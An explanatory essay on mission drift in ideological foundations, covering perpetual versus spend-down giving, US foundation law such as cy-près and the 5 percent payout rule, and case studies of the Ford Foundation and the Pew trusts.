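# Mission drift and planned closure in ideological foundations

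## How a foundation outlives its founder

A donor can endow a perpetual foundation, which spends roughly what its investments earn and keeps its capital, or one that spends down, which uses up its capital by a set date and then closes. The choice matters most to donors who want to advance a set of ideas, because the people running the foundation in fifty years may hold different ones. Critics say this happened at the Ford Foundation and the Pew trusts. The John M. Olin Foundation, which backed conservative scholarship, closed in 2005 to prevent this. People who fund AI safety work now face the same choice, and some of them think AI may transform the world within a few years.

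Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and earns 5 percent a year after inflation. If it spends only its returns, it can give $50 million a year forever, in today's money. If it instead spends everything evenly over 25 years, it can give about $71 million a year, or about 40 percent more. Over ten years, it could give about $130 million a year. The perpetual foundation's total giving overtakes that of the 25-year foundation in year 36, and it still has the original $1 billion. But comparing totals this way assumes that a grant in year 36 does as much good as a grant in year 1, and that whoever makes it still wants what the donor wanted.

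### Who decides after the donor dies

Founders in the United States usually use a private foundation, a tax-exempt grantmaking body run by trustees and usually funded by one donor or family. American law treats it differently from a public charity such as a church, a university or an aid organization. In *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, Thomas Troyer, who helped draft the Treasury's proposals on foundations in the 1960s, attributes this to a difference in outside scrutiny. A public charity needs a continuing flow of outside money, so outsiders look into what it does. A private foundation already has its money, and before 1969 most ran from year to year without any outsider knowing or caring much about what they did.

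A living donor usually dominates the foundation's board. After the donor dies, control passes to relatives or trusted associates, and when one of them dies or retires, the remaining trustees normally choose the replacement. Foundations have no shareholders or voters to object. After two or three rounds of replacements, the board may include nobody who ever met the founder.

Many families try to prevent drift by keeping seats on the board. *Family Foundation Trends*, based on Exponent Philanthropy's survey of foundations with few or no staff, reports that relatives hold 79 percent of board seats at the average family foundation and every seat at 46 percent of family foundations. But relatives don't always agree. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), a survey of family foundations, 16 percent reported conflict between generations over social, political or religious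 views, double the share in 2020.

A foundation's founding documents partly bind its trustees. They state a purpose, and a state attorney general can sue trustees who spend money outside it. But a purpose as broad as "education" or "the public good" leaves nearly every decision open, and no document can settle in advance how a later board will interpret those words. If the foundation is a corporation rather than a trust, its directors can often amend the charter too, within the limits of state law.

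A donor can write a narrow purpose instead, but a narrow purpose can become obsolete. A trust to run a sanatorium for a disease that doctors can now cure has money and no use for it. Courts handle such cases through cy-près, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". *Beyond Donor Intent* traces the doctrine to English courts of equity, which wanted a way to loosen restrictions that had stopped making sense. Under the Vermont Statutes' *Cy Pres* (2018) section, a trustee, an interested person or the attorney general can go to court once a purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The court redirects the money in a way consistent with the donor's charitable purposes, and the donor's heirs do not normally receive it.

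States differ on how far a charitable purpose must have failed before a court may change it. The New Hampshire General Court's *Cy Pres* section also covers purposes that have become obsolete or ineffective. Older law required proof that the donor had a general charitable intent beyond the project named in the gift. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that Vermont's section follows, presumes that intent. Lopez's *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* calls the code's section the most important revision of the courts' power since the nineteenth century. Under the traditional doctrine, a court may not redirect the money just because a better use for it appears, according to LawShelf's *Modification of Charitable Trusts*.

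Cy-près has limited relevance to the debate over mission drift because it applies when a foundation's stated purpose has failed. Trustees with a broad charter never need to request it and can move far from the founder's views without going to court.

### The 1969 Act and the 5 percent rule

Most of the rules that govern American foundations today come from the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which Congress passed after two decades of complaints that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their businesses. The Treasury found evidence for these complaints when it surveyed about 1,300 foundations in the mid-1960s. In 213 cases, a foundation held a fifth or more of a business, and according to Troyer about half of those holdings had paid the foundation nothing that year. The Act banned most dealings between a foundation and its insiders, limited how much of a business it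 could own, and required it to pay out money every year. The argument for the payout rule was that donors get their tax deduction at once, while charity might otherwise wait indefinitely for the money.

The Treasury had suggested a minimum annual payout of 3 to 3.5 percent of assets. Congress chose 6 percent or the foundation's whole income, whichever was greater. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, lawmakers assumed that investments would return 8 percent and inflation would take 2, so a foundation could pay 6 percent forever. But real returns were negative in the 1970s. By 1974 almost 5,000 grant-giving foundations, about 15 percent of those existing in 1969, had given up their status. The Roundtable, a donors' group that opposes higher payouts, blames the 6 percent rule, although the Act's other new burdens took effect at the same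 time. Congress cut the rate to 5 percent in 1976, and since 1981 the minimum has been 5 percent regardless of income.

The U.S. Code applies that rate to the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work, and then subtracts certain taxes. For example, a foundation with $10 million in investments may set aside 1.5 percent as working cash, leaving $9.85 million. Five percent of that is $492,500. If the investments earned $1 million that year, subtracting the 1.39 percent tax on that income lowers the requirement to $478,600. (The Roundtable's worked example adds the tax, but the statute subtracts it.) Grants and necessary operating expenses both count toward the requirement. A foundation that falls short owes a 30 percent tax on the missing amount and, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a further 100 percent if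 it does not make up the difference within 90 days of notice.

Five percent is the minimum, and the average foundation pays out more; the Roundtable estimates around 7.5 percent for 2010 to 2022. The largest foundations often pay out less. *Philanthropy's best-kept secret* (Arcot, 2026), a Fortune commentary, cites FoundationMark research showing that 17 of the 40 largest averaged under 5 percent over five years. They may still have complied with the law, because allowances for cash and taxes, and credit for overpaying in earlier years, can bring the actual figure below 5 percent. Some large foundations choose to pay out more than the minimum. The MacArthur Foundation's *Transparency for Accountability* (2026) announces a plan to exceed 6 percent again this year.

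Congress also considered putting an end date on every foundation. Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee wanted a limit of 25 years. The Senate Finance Committee approved his compromise, which would have ended foundations' tax benefits after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected it by 69 votes to 15. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* describes an earlier Treasury proposal, also never enacted, to limit the donor and related people to a quarter of the board's seats after 25 years. That would have sped up the turnover that worries donors with strong views. Federal law therefore leaves the lifespan of a foundation and the choice of its trustees to the donor and the board.

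### What counts as drift

People use "mission drift" in several ways, but here it means a lasting departure from the founder's stated aims or known outlook, whether for better or worse.

Mission drift is easiest to identify when a foundation departs from its written terms. If a trust deed reserves the money for scholarships in one county and the trustees build a museum with it, anyone can compare the deed with the accounts, and a court can order a remedy.

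Departure from the donor's known outlook is much harder to judge. In such cases, the documents permit the grants, but the donor's speeches, letters and earlier gifts suggest that he would have hated them. No court will enforce an outlook that the donor never wrote down, and the evidence for it may be thin. Charles Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops and gave nearly all of it to what became The Atlantic Philanthropies, rarely explained his thinking. He handed colleagues copies of an essay by Andrew Carnegie and let them work out the message, according to *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010), a Duke University study. Better records would not fully solve the problem, because donors change their minds while they live, and nobody can know what a man who died in 1947 would have thought by 1977.

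Under this definition, a foundation that changes its method but keeps its aim has not drifted, though critics often say it has. The Leon Levine Foundation, with $2 billion from the founder of the Family Dollar stores, supports Jewish organizations and disadvantaged people in North and South Carolina. Levine wanted it to close within 50 years but left future boards wide latitude, because he expected both the problems and the groups working on them to change. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025) reports that the foundation's president now talks of endowing local nonprofits, which would be a new method that Levine had allowed for. Drift is harder to judge when the donor saw the method as part of the outlook. A donor who believed in self-help, for example, might want poverty to fall and still object if his trustees tried to reduce it by lobbying for larger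 welfare payments.

Surveys give little evidence of how common each of these is. In a National Center for Family Philanthropy survey, 63 percent of family foundations said they follow the founder's intent "very closely", but the boards were reporting on themselves, and the founder was still active at 56 percent of the foundations. In the same survey, the share saying that the founder's values and wishes influence their giving "a lot" fell from 76 percent in 2015 to 67 percent in 2020 and 58 percent in the latest round. Part of that fall may come from a change in sampling, which brought in more foundations created before 1950. The figures also don't show whether boards that are less influenced by the founder have changed their methods, their aims, or neither.

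### How many plan to close

In the same survey, with data from 2024, 13 percent of family foundations had decided to limit their lifespan, up from 9 percent in both earlier rounds. 28 percent had chosen perpetuity, 26 percent revisit the question from time to time, and 32 percent had made no decision. Exponent Philanthropy's *Should Your Foundation Exist Forever?*, from 2025, reports that 76 percent were planning for perpetuity, 16 percent were undecided and 9 percent were spending down, over 13 years on average. The share with a planned end is roughly one in ten in both surveys, but the share planning for perpetuity is much higher in Exponent's. Exponent surveys foundations with few or no staff, so the populations differ. The wording probably matters too, since many boards that have never discussed an ending would say they plan to carry on if asked.

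The Bridgespan Group's *Highlights from analysis of 52 US-based foundations* covers foundations that have spent down, or announced plans to, since 2000. The donor made the decision in half the cases and successor trustees did in the other half. The median time allowed for spending down was ten years. Closing can protect a donor's intent, but trustees go against the donor's wishes if they close a foundation that was meant to be permanent.

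Some foundations also plan to close for reasons that have little to do with ideology. Proscio groups the reasons for spending down Atlantic, which Feeney set up in 1982, into four. The trustees feared that later leaders would dilute the mission, and they thought perpetual foundations grow slow and self-absorbed. Feeney enjoyed giving and wanted to see the results. The trustees also wanted to make very large grants while the opportunities were there. Only the fear of dilution concerns drift, and it was more about a founder's temperament than a creed. One trustee admitted to Proscio that nobody had ever shown that a big grant now is worth more than five smaller ones later.

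The board formally decided to spend down the foundation in 2002, after a new chief executive pointed out that its current rate of giving was already doing so. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *In Their Own Words* (2021) describes what followed. In 2011 Feeney, unhappy with rising costs and what he saw as a lack of clarity and rigor, handed leadership to a colleague of twenty years, a correction he could make because he was still alive. Atlantic finished committing its grants in 2016 and closed in September 2020, having given away $8 billion. Its leaders concluded that they should have started winding down old programs and launching the final ones several years earlier.

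The Gates Foundation is attempting the same thing on a far larger scale. In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that it would close on December 31, 2045, because there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to the money. The foundation expects to spend more than $200 billion by then. Its latest annual letter, *The road to 2045* (2026), keeps the date and sets three goals to reach by it. The foundation had always meant to close eventually. Its first charter, from 2000, set the closure several decades after the founders' deaths, and by 2025 the plan was to close 20 years after Gates's death. Channels TV's *Gates Foundation To Spend $200bn Through 2045 When It Will Shut Down* notes that the new date required a change to the charter. Gates was alive to ask for that change, but if he had died first, his successors might have used the same power of amendment to delay the closure.

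## The Ford Foundation and the resignation of Henry Ford II

The Ford Foundation is probably the best-known case of alleged mission drift. In December 1976 Henry Ford II, a grandson of the carmaker Henry Ford, resigned from its board with a letter complaining, among other things, that its staff had lost sight of the business fortune that funded it. Many conservative donors concluded that a perpetual foundation would eventually turn against its founder's beliefs, but the case is less clear than that, mainly because the founders wrote down almost nothing about what they wanted.

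### A gift with few instructions

Edsel Ford, Henry Ford's son and the president of the Ford Motor Company, set up the foundation in January 1936 with $25,000. Congress had raised inheritance taxes the year before, and tax seems to have been the main reason for the far larger gifts that followed. If the younger Fords had inherited all the family's stock, they would have owed more than $300 million in tax and would have had to sell enough shares to lose control of the company. Instead, Henry and Edsel willed a large block of nonvoting shares to the foundation, so the family kept the voting shares. They also had the foundation pay the remaining inheritance taxes, about $40 million.

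The charter committed the money to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". According to the Ford Foundation's own history, family members at first ran it in Michigan and gave to many kinds of organizations. Edsel Ford died in 1943 and Henry Ford in 1947, and their bequests made it the largest foundation in the world. By the 1950s it had four times the assets of the Rockefeller Foundation, its closest rival.

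Henry Ford had strong opinions about charity. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Henry Ford and the Ford Foundation* quotes him as saying in 1923 that he had "no patience with professional charity", which he thought killed the kindness in giving. He gave away about a third of his income and liked to make small gifts to individuals. In 1914 he put about $14 million into a Detroit hospital for people who could afford to pay something toward their care and didn't want to feel like charity cases. But neither he nor Edsel told the foundation's trustees to follow any of these views.

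### How the family gave up control

Henry Ford II became the foundation's president in 1943, in his mid-twenties. In 1948, while his grandfather's will was still in probate, he signed a document stating that the family would have no more influence over the foundation than other board members, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. In 1952, he explained why to the Cox Committee, a House committee investigating foundations. The sums were so large, he testified, that "it would hardly be right for one family" to decide how to spend them. He and his brother Benson ended up with two of the board's 16 votes.

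Henry Ford II also appointed a committee, led by the San Francisco lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, to work out how the foundation should spend its money. Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report* dates the committee's report to 1949. The committee proposed research to help policymakers, more economics and social science, academic exchange with other countries, and more equal access to education. In 1950 the trustees, chaired by Ford II, set the foundation's direction in their own report, which gave the foundation's purpose as "the advancement of the ideals and principles of democracy".

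The foundation then took on an international mission and moved to New York in 1953. In December 1955 it began a large sale of Ford Motor stock to support private colleges, and eventually sold its whole stake. When Ford II's grandson joined the board in 2019, the Ford Foundation described all this as a deliberate process of becoming independent, guided by Ford II. Ford II stepped down as chairman in 1956 but remained a trustee for another 20 years.

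### The grants that angered conservatives

The foundation was already liberal in the 1950s, in that its leaders trusted experts, international cooperation and government. Some conservatives suspected its overseas programs of being anti-American. But it did little directly about race, which staff understood to be a forbidden subject under Henry Heald, its president until the mid-1960s. That changed under his successor, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In August 1966 Bundy called full equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 percent of the foundation's domestic program spending between 1965 and 1970.

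Most of this money went to moderate organizations. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, education and housing, received by far the most, and the legal arm of the NAACP received $1 million for a legal aid program. Some scholars have since criticized the foundation from the left for steering the civil rights movement away from protest. At the time, the angriest reaction came from white supremacists, who called for a boycott of Ford cars. Ford II was running the car company, so dealers complained to him about grants he no longer controlled.

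Two sets of grants caused particular trouble. In 1967 the foundation gave $475,000 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, partly for a voter registration drive in Black neighborhoods. Critics saw it as an attempt to get Carl Stokes elected as the city's first Black mayor. After the assassination of Robert F. Kennedy in 1968, the foundation made grants to several of his former aides. *Mid life crisis at the Ford* (Winfrey, 1977), a New York Times article, reports Bundy's admission that the foundation had explained both decisions poorly and that people saw them as "excessively political". In 1969, the year of the Tax Reform Act, Bundy appeared before the House of Representatives over the Cleveland grant. The foundation later funded lawsuits over ethnic rights and the environment, and helped build public interest law, in which lawyers sue on behalf of a cause or a group.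 Ford II objected to the funding of public interest law firms.

He also fell out with Bundy over the Henry Ford Hospital, which was in financial trouble after the 1967 Detroit riots. Benson Ford asked the foundation for help three times without success. When Ford II asked, Bundy told him that hospitals weren't part of the program. Ford II's wife, Cristina, then reminded Bundy that "the old man" had left his billions to the foundation instead of to his children. The foundation eventually gave the hospital $100 million, on the understanding that it would give no more. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, which takes most of this story from a family history by Peter Collier and David Horowitz, adds that Ford II later compared getting the money to "pulling teeth". Another trustee replied that no other hospital had received so much.

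Soon afterward the trustees, Ford II among them, considered closing the foundation, Winfrey reports. It had been spending about $10 million a month more than its income, and when the stock market fell, its assets dropped from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion within a year. The trustees decided instead to cut its budget and staff by nearly half over four years.

### The resignation letter

Ford II surprised the other trustees by sending them his resignation letter on December 11, 1976. The New York Times reported it on its front page on January 12, 1977, so some accounts date the resignation to 1976 and others to 1977.

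In the best-known passage of his resignation letter, Ford II called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and wrote that this would shock many professionals in philanthropy. He found it hard to see any recognition of this in the foundation's work, and harder still among its grantees, especially universities. He said he wasn't accusing grantmakers of being socialists. He thought the economic system that had paid for the foundation was probably worth preserving, and he asked the trustees to consider how to "strengthen and improve its progenitor".

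He also complained about how the foundation worked. It had half its former income, he wrote, but was still addressing as many problems as it had 10 or 15 years earlier, and he suspected that it was spreading itself too thin. He thought the staff were turning inward and rejecting ideas from outside, a "not invented here" attitude he considered a risk for any large institution. According to Time, he complained that the public had only a "blurred" idea of the foundation. After 33 years as a trustee, he described it as a source of pride and also of "frustration and sometimes plain irritation", and he praised its "magnificent record of achievement".

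Only the passage about capitalism has much to do with ideology. A conservative foundation could also have too many programs and an inward-looking staff, and the trustees of Atlantic Philanthropies gave similar reasons for closing a foundation whose politics nobody disputed. The other complaints apply to large, old institutions in general, so they are little evidence that the Ford Foundation had moved to the left.

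Inside the foundation, the letter changed little. Several officers told Winfrey that if Ford II felt so strongly, he should have stayed on the board and helped fix things. In the annual report, Bundy praised him for broadening the board, which Bundy said had kept it from doing only what Henry Ford liked. Outsiders quickly reduced the letter to its best line. By May 1977, The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* was joking that Ford II would surely approve of a grant for arms control research, since nuclear war would be bad for free enterprise. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* calls the resignation an "origin story and cautionary tale" for conservative donors, one of whom, John Olin, ordered his own foundation to spend all its money and close.

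### The charge of drift

Martin Morse Wooster, a historian at the Capital Research Center, made the fullest case against the foundation in a book on donor intent, first published in 1994, that went through four editions. He thought drift had a predictable direction. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A History of Mission Drift* (2007) quotes his view that people who create great fortunes tend to be conservative or libertarian, while heirs and foundation executives tend to be liberal or socialist. If he was right, each new generation of trustees and staff would move a businessman's foundation further left, even if no one planned it.

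In *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (Philanthropy Daily, 2018), Wooster argued that the resignation showed how far the foundation had moved from the goals of both Ford II and his grandfather. He accepted that Ford II had supported most of its early work, but thought that he began to worry after giving up the chairmanship in 1956. Wooster considered the hospital dispute the best evidence that Ford II resigned over donor intent, because the foundation had refused to use Henry Ford's money to help a hospital he had cared about more than almost any other cause.

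The Capital Research Center also complains that the foundation gave little to its home city, Detroit. By its count, organizations there received $698,000 from the foundation in 2005, while a single Washington think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, received more than $1.7 million. It also counts at least $50 million in grants to left-wing policy groups in 2015. These figures show where the money went, but they can't show that the founders would have objected, since the charter mentions neither Detroit nor free enterprise.

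The Philanthropy Roundtable has been more careful. Its guide for donors, *Protecting Your Legacy* (Florino and Bass, 2020), notes that people often cite Ford as one of the worst violations of donor intent, but attributes the problem to "donor neglect". Henry and Edsel left no clear directions, and Ford II then worsened the damage by giving up family control. Adam Meyerson, then the Roundtable's president, had used the same phrase in a 2012 Wall Street Journal opinion piece. He warned donors that a perpetual foundation would probably drift unless they took concrete steps to prevent it.

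### Fleishman's reply

Joel Fleishman, a law professor at Duke University and former foundation executive, thinks conservatives have turned a complicated story into a myth. He argues in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, an excerpt from a 2017 book, that the foundation can't have departed from donor intent because nobody had stated any. The charter allowed almost anything charitable.

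He adds that Ford II himself appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's mission, played a dominant role in choosing its senior officers and recruited trustees from outside the family. In a 1973 oral history interview, three years before he resigned, Ford II still thought the Gaither report was good. He blamed himself for "being so stupid as a young kid" and not realizing that he would lose control, which he said had happened as soon as the board began to grow. Fleishman calls this "donor remorse". In his reading, Ford II regretted losing power over an institution he largely admired.

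Fleishman also argues that a man deeply opposed to the foundation's work would not have stayed on its board for a decade after Bundy's turn to civil rights. Ford II did disagree with the staff, as trustees of any healthy organization do. As late as 2003, a Detroit newspaper reported that he had "stormed out" of a board meeting, which never happened. Fleishman rejects even the phrase "donor neglect", because Ford II had been closely involved for most of his adult life. He suspects that the Roundtable has kept repeating the story because it fears drift to the left more than drift in general, and he worries that it has frightened donors away from creating permanent foundations.

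### Does "donor neglect" answer the charge?

Fleishman is right that the trustees broke no instructions. The foundation was slow to act on race, but its grants of the 1960s fit the mission that Ford II had approved. The Gaither committee had called for more equal access to education, and the trustees' report of 1950 listed "equal rights and equal opportunity" among the principles of democracy.

The fortune came from Henry and Edsel, not Ford II, though both sides also treat him as the donor. His disappointment in 1976 is therefore weak evidence of what they had wanted. Edsel's views on giving are hard to reconstruct, but Henry's are not, and a large professional foundation with programs around the world was close to the opposite of what he admired. By Henry's standard, the foundation had drifted by the early 1950s, when his grandson was in charge and approved of the result. The usual account,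 in which Bundy and his staff took over a conservative institution in the 1960s, dates the change at least a decade too late and attributes it to the wrong people.

The hospital dispute is stronger evidence for Wooster's side, because Henry Ford plainly cared about the hospital and Bundy at first gave that no weight. But the foundation did pay in the end, and $100 million was a very large grant. By comparison, all the grants it approved in 1976 totaled $127 million.

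So "donor neglect" is an answer to the accusation that trustees betrayed the founders, but not to John Olin's worry that people who didn't share his principles would end up spending his money. If anything, it explains how that happens. The Fords gave the trustees a very broad purpose and then gave up control of the board, so the foundation came to reflect the beliefs of whoever ran it. Ford II's remark about losing control describes this process quite exactly. But the Ford case doesn't show whether a clear written purpose, or a family that kept its seats, would have prevented it, because the Fords tried neither.

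It's also unclear that anyone should regret the result. In the early 1920s Henry Ford's newspaper, the Dearborn Independent, ran weekly front-page articles about an imagined Jewish conspiracy. The Roundtable calls him "an outright bigot" in an article that also praises his ideas about self-reliance. People who want the foundation to return to his outlook usually mean his faith in free enterprise and leave out the rest. That is sensible, but they too are choosing which parts of the donor's outlook to honor. The founders did get what they most clearly wanted from the gift, which was to pass the company on without losing control of it.

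### The family returns

No Ford sat on the board for more than 40 years after the resignation. Relations improved under Darren Walker, who became president in 2013 and kept the family informed about the foundation's work. Detroit went bankrupt that year, and the foundation contributed about $125 million to the "Grand Bargain", a deal to bring the city out of bankruptcy while protecting its pensions and art museum. The foundation opened a Detroit office in 2017. *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their long estrangement*, by Walker and Henry Ford II's son Edsel Ford II, puts the foundation's spending on Detroit and related Ford family institutions at nearly $380 million in the decade after the bankruptcy. Edsel's son, Henry Ford III, joined the board in 2019.

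Walker also quoted the resignation letter in a 2015 essay announcing that the foundation would concentrate on inequality. He cited its line about a creature of capitalism and argued that strengthening capitalism meant spreading its benefits more widely. Henry Ford III agrees with him. In the Ford Foundation's *Extending privilege featuring Valerie Rockefeller and Henry Ford III*, a recorded conversation, he complained that people quote one paragraph of his grandfather's letter and skip the next, about philanthropy's role in improving capitalism. He thought his grandfather would be "extremely proud" of the foundation's work today, though he is a trustee and was guessing. Ford II did write both "strengthen" and "improve", and conservatives have tended to emphasize the first word while Walker has emphasized the second.

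Heather Gerken, a constitutional lawyer who had led Yale Law School, succeeded Walker in November 2025. Her first letter as president, *The urgent work of our moment*, says that Henry Ford II and the trustees gave the foundation its democratic mission in 1950 "in perpetuity". The Art of Association's *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation* describes this as a return to first principles but predicts that the foundation will remain firmly liberal.

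In October 2026 Gerken announced the foundation's largest change of strategy since 2015. She calls the plan "an evolution, not a revolution" (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more weight behind democracy* (Pollard, 2026) lists seven new programs, including democratic governance, trustworthy information, inclusive economies and racial justice. The foundation now has $18 billion and expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027. Some existing programs will end, but the foundation hasn't announced which grantees will lose their funding.

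Opinions of the foundation still divide largely along political lines. JD Vance, now the vice president, called Ford and similar foundations "cancers on American society" when he was running for the Senate in 2021. But in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call* (Luttig, 2026), J. Michael Luttig, a conservative former federal judge, praised the new strategy for defending the rule of law.

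The 1950 report gives the foundation a more definite purpose than the charter does, but trustees wrote the report three years after Henry Ford died. It has also proved almost as flexible as the charter. Under the same commitment to democracy, Heald's staff avoided the subject of race, Bundy raised spending on it to 40 percent of the domestic program total, Walker reorganized the foundation around inequality, and Gerken is now reorganizing it around the rule of law.

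## The Pew trusts and a written statement of purpose

The Pew family of Philadelphia wrote down a purpose and kept control of the board, neither of which the Fords had done. In 1957 J. Howard Pew, who had run the Sun Oil Company for 35 years, gave one of the family's trusts a charter setting out what it should teach Americans about government and free markets. After he died in 1971, relatives and business colleagues stayed in charge of the money. Yet by 1993, according to a count by conservative critics, the trusts were giving nothing to conservative groups.

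### Four donors, seven trusts

J. Howard Pew, Joseph Pew Jr., Mary Ethel Pew and Mabel Pew Myrin, four children of Sun Oil's founder, Joseph N. Pew, created the seven trusts between 1948 and 1979. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Pursuit of a Better Future* (2023) values their first gift, 880,000 Sun Oil shares, at about $50 million. In 1956 the family set up the Glenmede Trust Company to manage its giving. J. Howard's own trust, the Freedom Trust, followed in 1957, and several of the others began when one of the siblings died.

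The siblings cared about different things. Mary Ethel had been a volunteer nurse and was interested in health care. Mabel's interests included soil conservation and early childhood education. Joseph Jr. gave $1 million to the Pennsylvania Republican Party, but he also suggested a program, begun in 1949, to help Black colleges. InfluenceWatch describes all four as Republicans but only the two brothers as conservatives. The family's first grants included $30,000 to the American Red Cross and $95,000 to a cancer research institute.

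Only two of the seven trusts have a restricted purpose, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Consolidated Financial Statements and Independent Auditors’ Report* (2025). They are Mary Ethel's Medical Trust, which can pay only for medical work, and the Freedom Trust. With the other five, as with Ford, critics can appeal only to what they know of the donors' outlook.

### The Freedom Trust charter

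J. Howard Pew thought the New Deal was a "government cartel" worse than any private one. He sat on the board of the Foundation for Economic Education, an early free-market group, and gave millions to the Christian Freedom Foundation, which sent an economics newsletter to 180,000 ministers twice a month. For four decades he also chaired the board of Grove City College, a conservative Christian college in Pennsylvania.

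He put these beliefs into the trust's charter. Philanthropy Roundtable's *J. Howard Pew* reprints the trust's aims, which were to "acquaint the American people with the evils of bureaucracy" and "the values of a ...", to warn them about "the false promises of socialism and a planned economy", and to teach that freedom depends on Christian faith. When Pew died, nearly all of his remaining $100 million went to this trust. The other Pew trusts held about $900 million.

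Few donors have left a clearer record of what they believed. But the charter's aims are beliefs to spread, and they name no organization to spread them. Pew relied on the trustees to choose the organizations, and the family had tried to make sure the right people would be trustees. Fiero's *The Pew Charitable Trusts*, a history of the organization up to 1999, describes a special agreement on how Glenmede's board would choose new members, meant to preserve the founders' vision. Nine of the board's twelve original directors were major Sun Oil shareholders.

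### How the grants changed

Beuttler's *Pew Memorial Trust* recounts that while J. Howard was alive, the trusts supported the evangelist Billy Graham, the magazine *Christianity Today*, and Christian colleges and seminaries. They also gave to hospitals, medical research and Philadelphia charities. The trusts gave anonymously because the family believed the Bible required it.

Robert Dunlop, who had already succeeded him as president of Sun Oil, became the next chairman of the grants committee. R. Anderson Pew, a family member, followed Dunlop. The trusts' yearly giving rose from $9.4 million in 1970 to $49.6 million in 1978, partly because new federal tax rules led Glenmede to sell some of its stock and invest for a higher return. The committee began to fund environmental work in 1974.

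The Roundtable dates the erosion of the Freedom Trust's charter to 1977. That is probably too early, or the erosion was at least slower than that date suggests. Beuttler writes that the trusts supported conservative think tanks, including the American Enterprise Institute, in the 1970s and 1980s. Robert Lerner and Althea Nagai, who studied Pew's grants for the Capital Research Center in 1995, found that conservative organizations received $2.4 million in 1981, ten years after J. Howard's death.

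The trusts first changed how they worked. Until the late 1970s, the committee mostly answered requests, often from organizations that family members already knew. In March 1979 it decided to start its own projects and hired consultants to help design them. In 1982 a new health policy program made four grants totaling $9 million. The trusts now needed people who knew particular fields, and in 1983 they hired Rebecca Rimel, a nurse who taught neurosurgery at the University of Virginia. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *A History of Progress and Results* calls her the trusts' first staff member with specific expertise.

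Thomas Langfitt, a doctor, became Glenmede's president in 1986. The next year he put all grantmaking into a single division, with the old grants committee as its board. InfluenceWatch says he fired 95 percent of the staff and made Rimel executive director in 1986, but Pew dates her promotion to 1988. She became president in 1994 and stayed until 2020. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rebecca Rimel to Step Down as CEO of Pew Charitable Trusts* (2019) reports that the staff grew from fewer than 10 people to more than 1,000 during her time there.

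Running the seven trusts as one pool made it easier to satisfy the Freedom Trust's terms without changing any plans. Suppose an organization wants to spend $20 million on elections and religion and $80 million on the environment, and $15 million of its money is restricted to American government and religion. It can put that $15 million toward the first program, use unrestricted money for everything else, and carry out the plan it would have chosen anyway. A restriction changes how much is spent on a purpose only if the trustees would otherwise have spent less than the restricted amount on it.

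The Lerner and Nagai study is the best evidence of how the trusts' grants changed. By 1986 liberal groups were receiving three times as much as conservative ones. Conservative groups received nothing in 1993 and $150,000 in 1994, when liberal groups received 40 times as much. The 1993 figure is the most significant because it means that not even the Freedom Trust was funding organizations that Lerner and Nagai considered conservative.

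But the sums were small compared with Pew's other grants. Forty times $150,000 is $6 million, and Pew granted almost $167 million in 1993. The $2.4 million for conservative groups in 1981 was probably less than 5 percent of that year's total too, since Pew was already giving $51 million a year by 1979. In both periods, most of the money went to organizations the study put on neither side. The researchers were also working for a group that opposed Pew's direction, and another researcher might have classified some grantees differently.

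Pew's environmental spending grew from an expected $22.5 million in 1997 to $52 million in 2000. *Nation's Leading Foundations Violate Donor Intent* (Wooster, 2002) found that Pew made a $6 million grant in 2000 to the National Environmental Trust, a lobbying group that Pew had helped create and that wanted much stricter limits on air pollution. Pew also spent $40.1 million on campaign finance reform between 1994 and 2004. Philadelphia's share of Pew's funding fell from 56 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2017.

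Pew was using an oil fortune to pay for campaigns that oil companies opposed. But not all of the newer grants lean left. In 2017 Pew supported a Pennsylvania law that moved new state employees out of traditional pensions, and critics on the left attacked its pension research.

### Becoming a public charity

Pew then changed from a private foundation to a public charity. A private foundation can run its own programs or lobby only within tight limits, and Pew wanted to do more of both, though Rimel said at the time that it had made no decision to lobby. A public charity needs support from several independent sources, and Pew qualified because the Internal Revenue Service treated the seven trusts as separate donors. Education Week's *Pew Seeks Flexibility Through New 'Public Charity' Status* (2003) estimates that the change saved about $4 million a year in tax.

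Published dates for the change range from 2002 to 2004. The IRS approved it in April 2003, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Change Afoot at Pew Trusts* (2003), and two Pennsylvania courts also consented. It took effect on January 1, 2004, the date Pew announced in a Pew Research Center press release (2004). The Pew Charitable Trusts' *History* now gives 2002, probably because Pew set up the new corporation that year.

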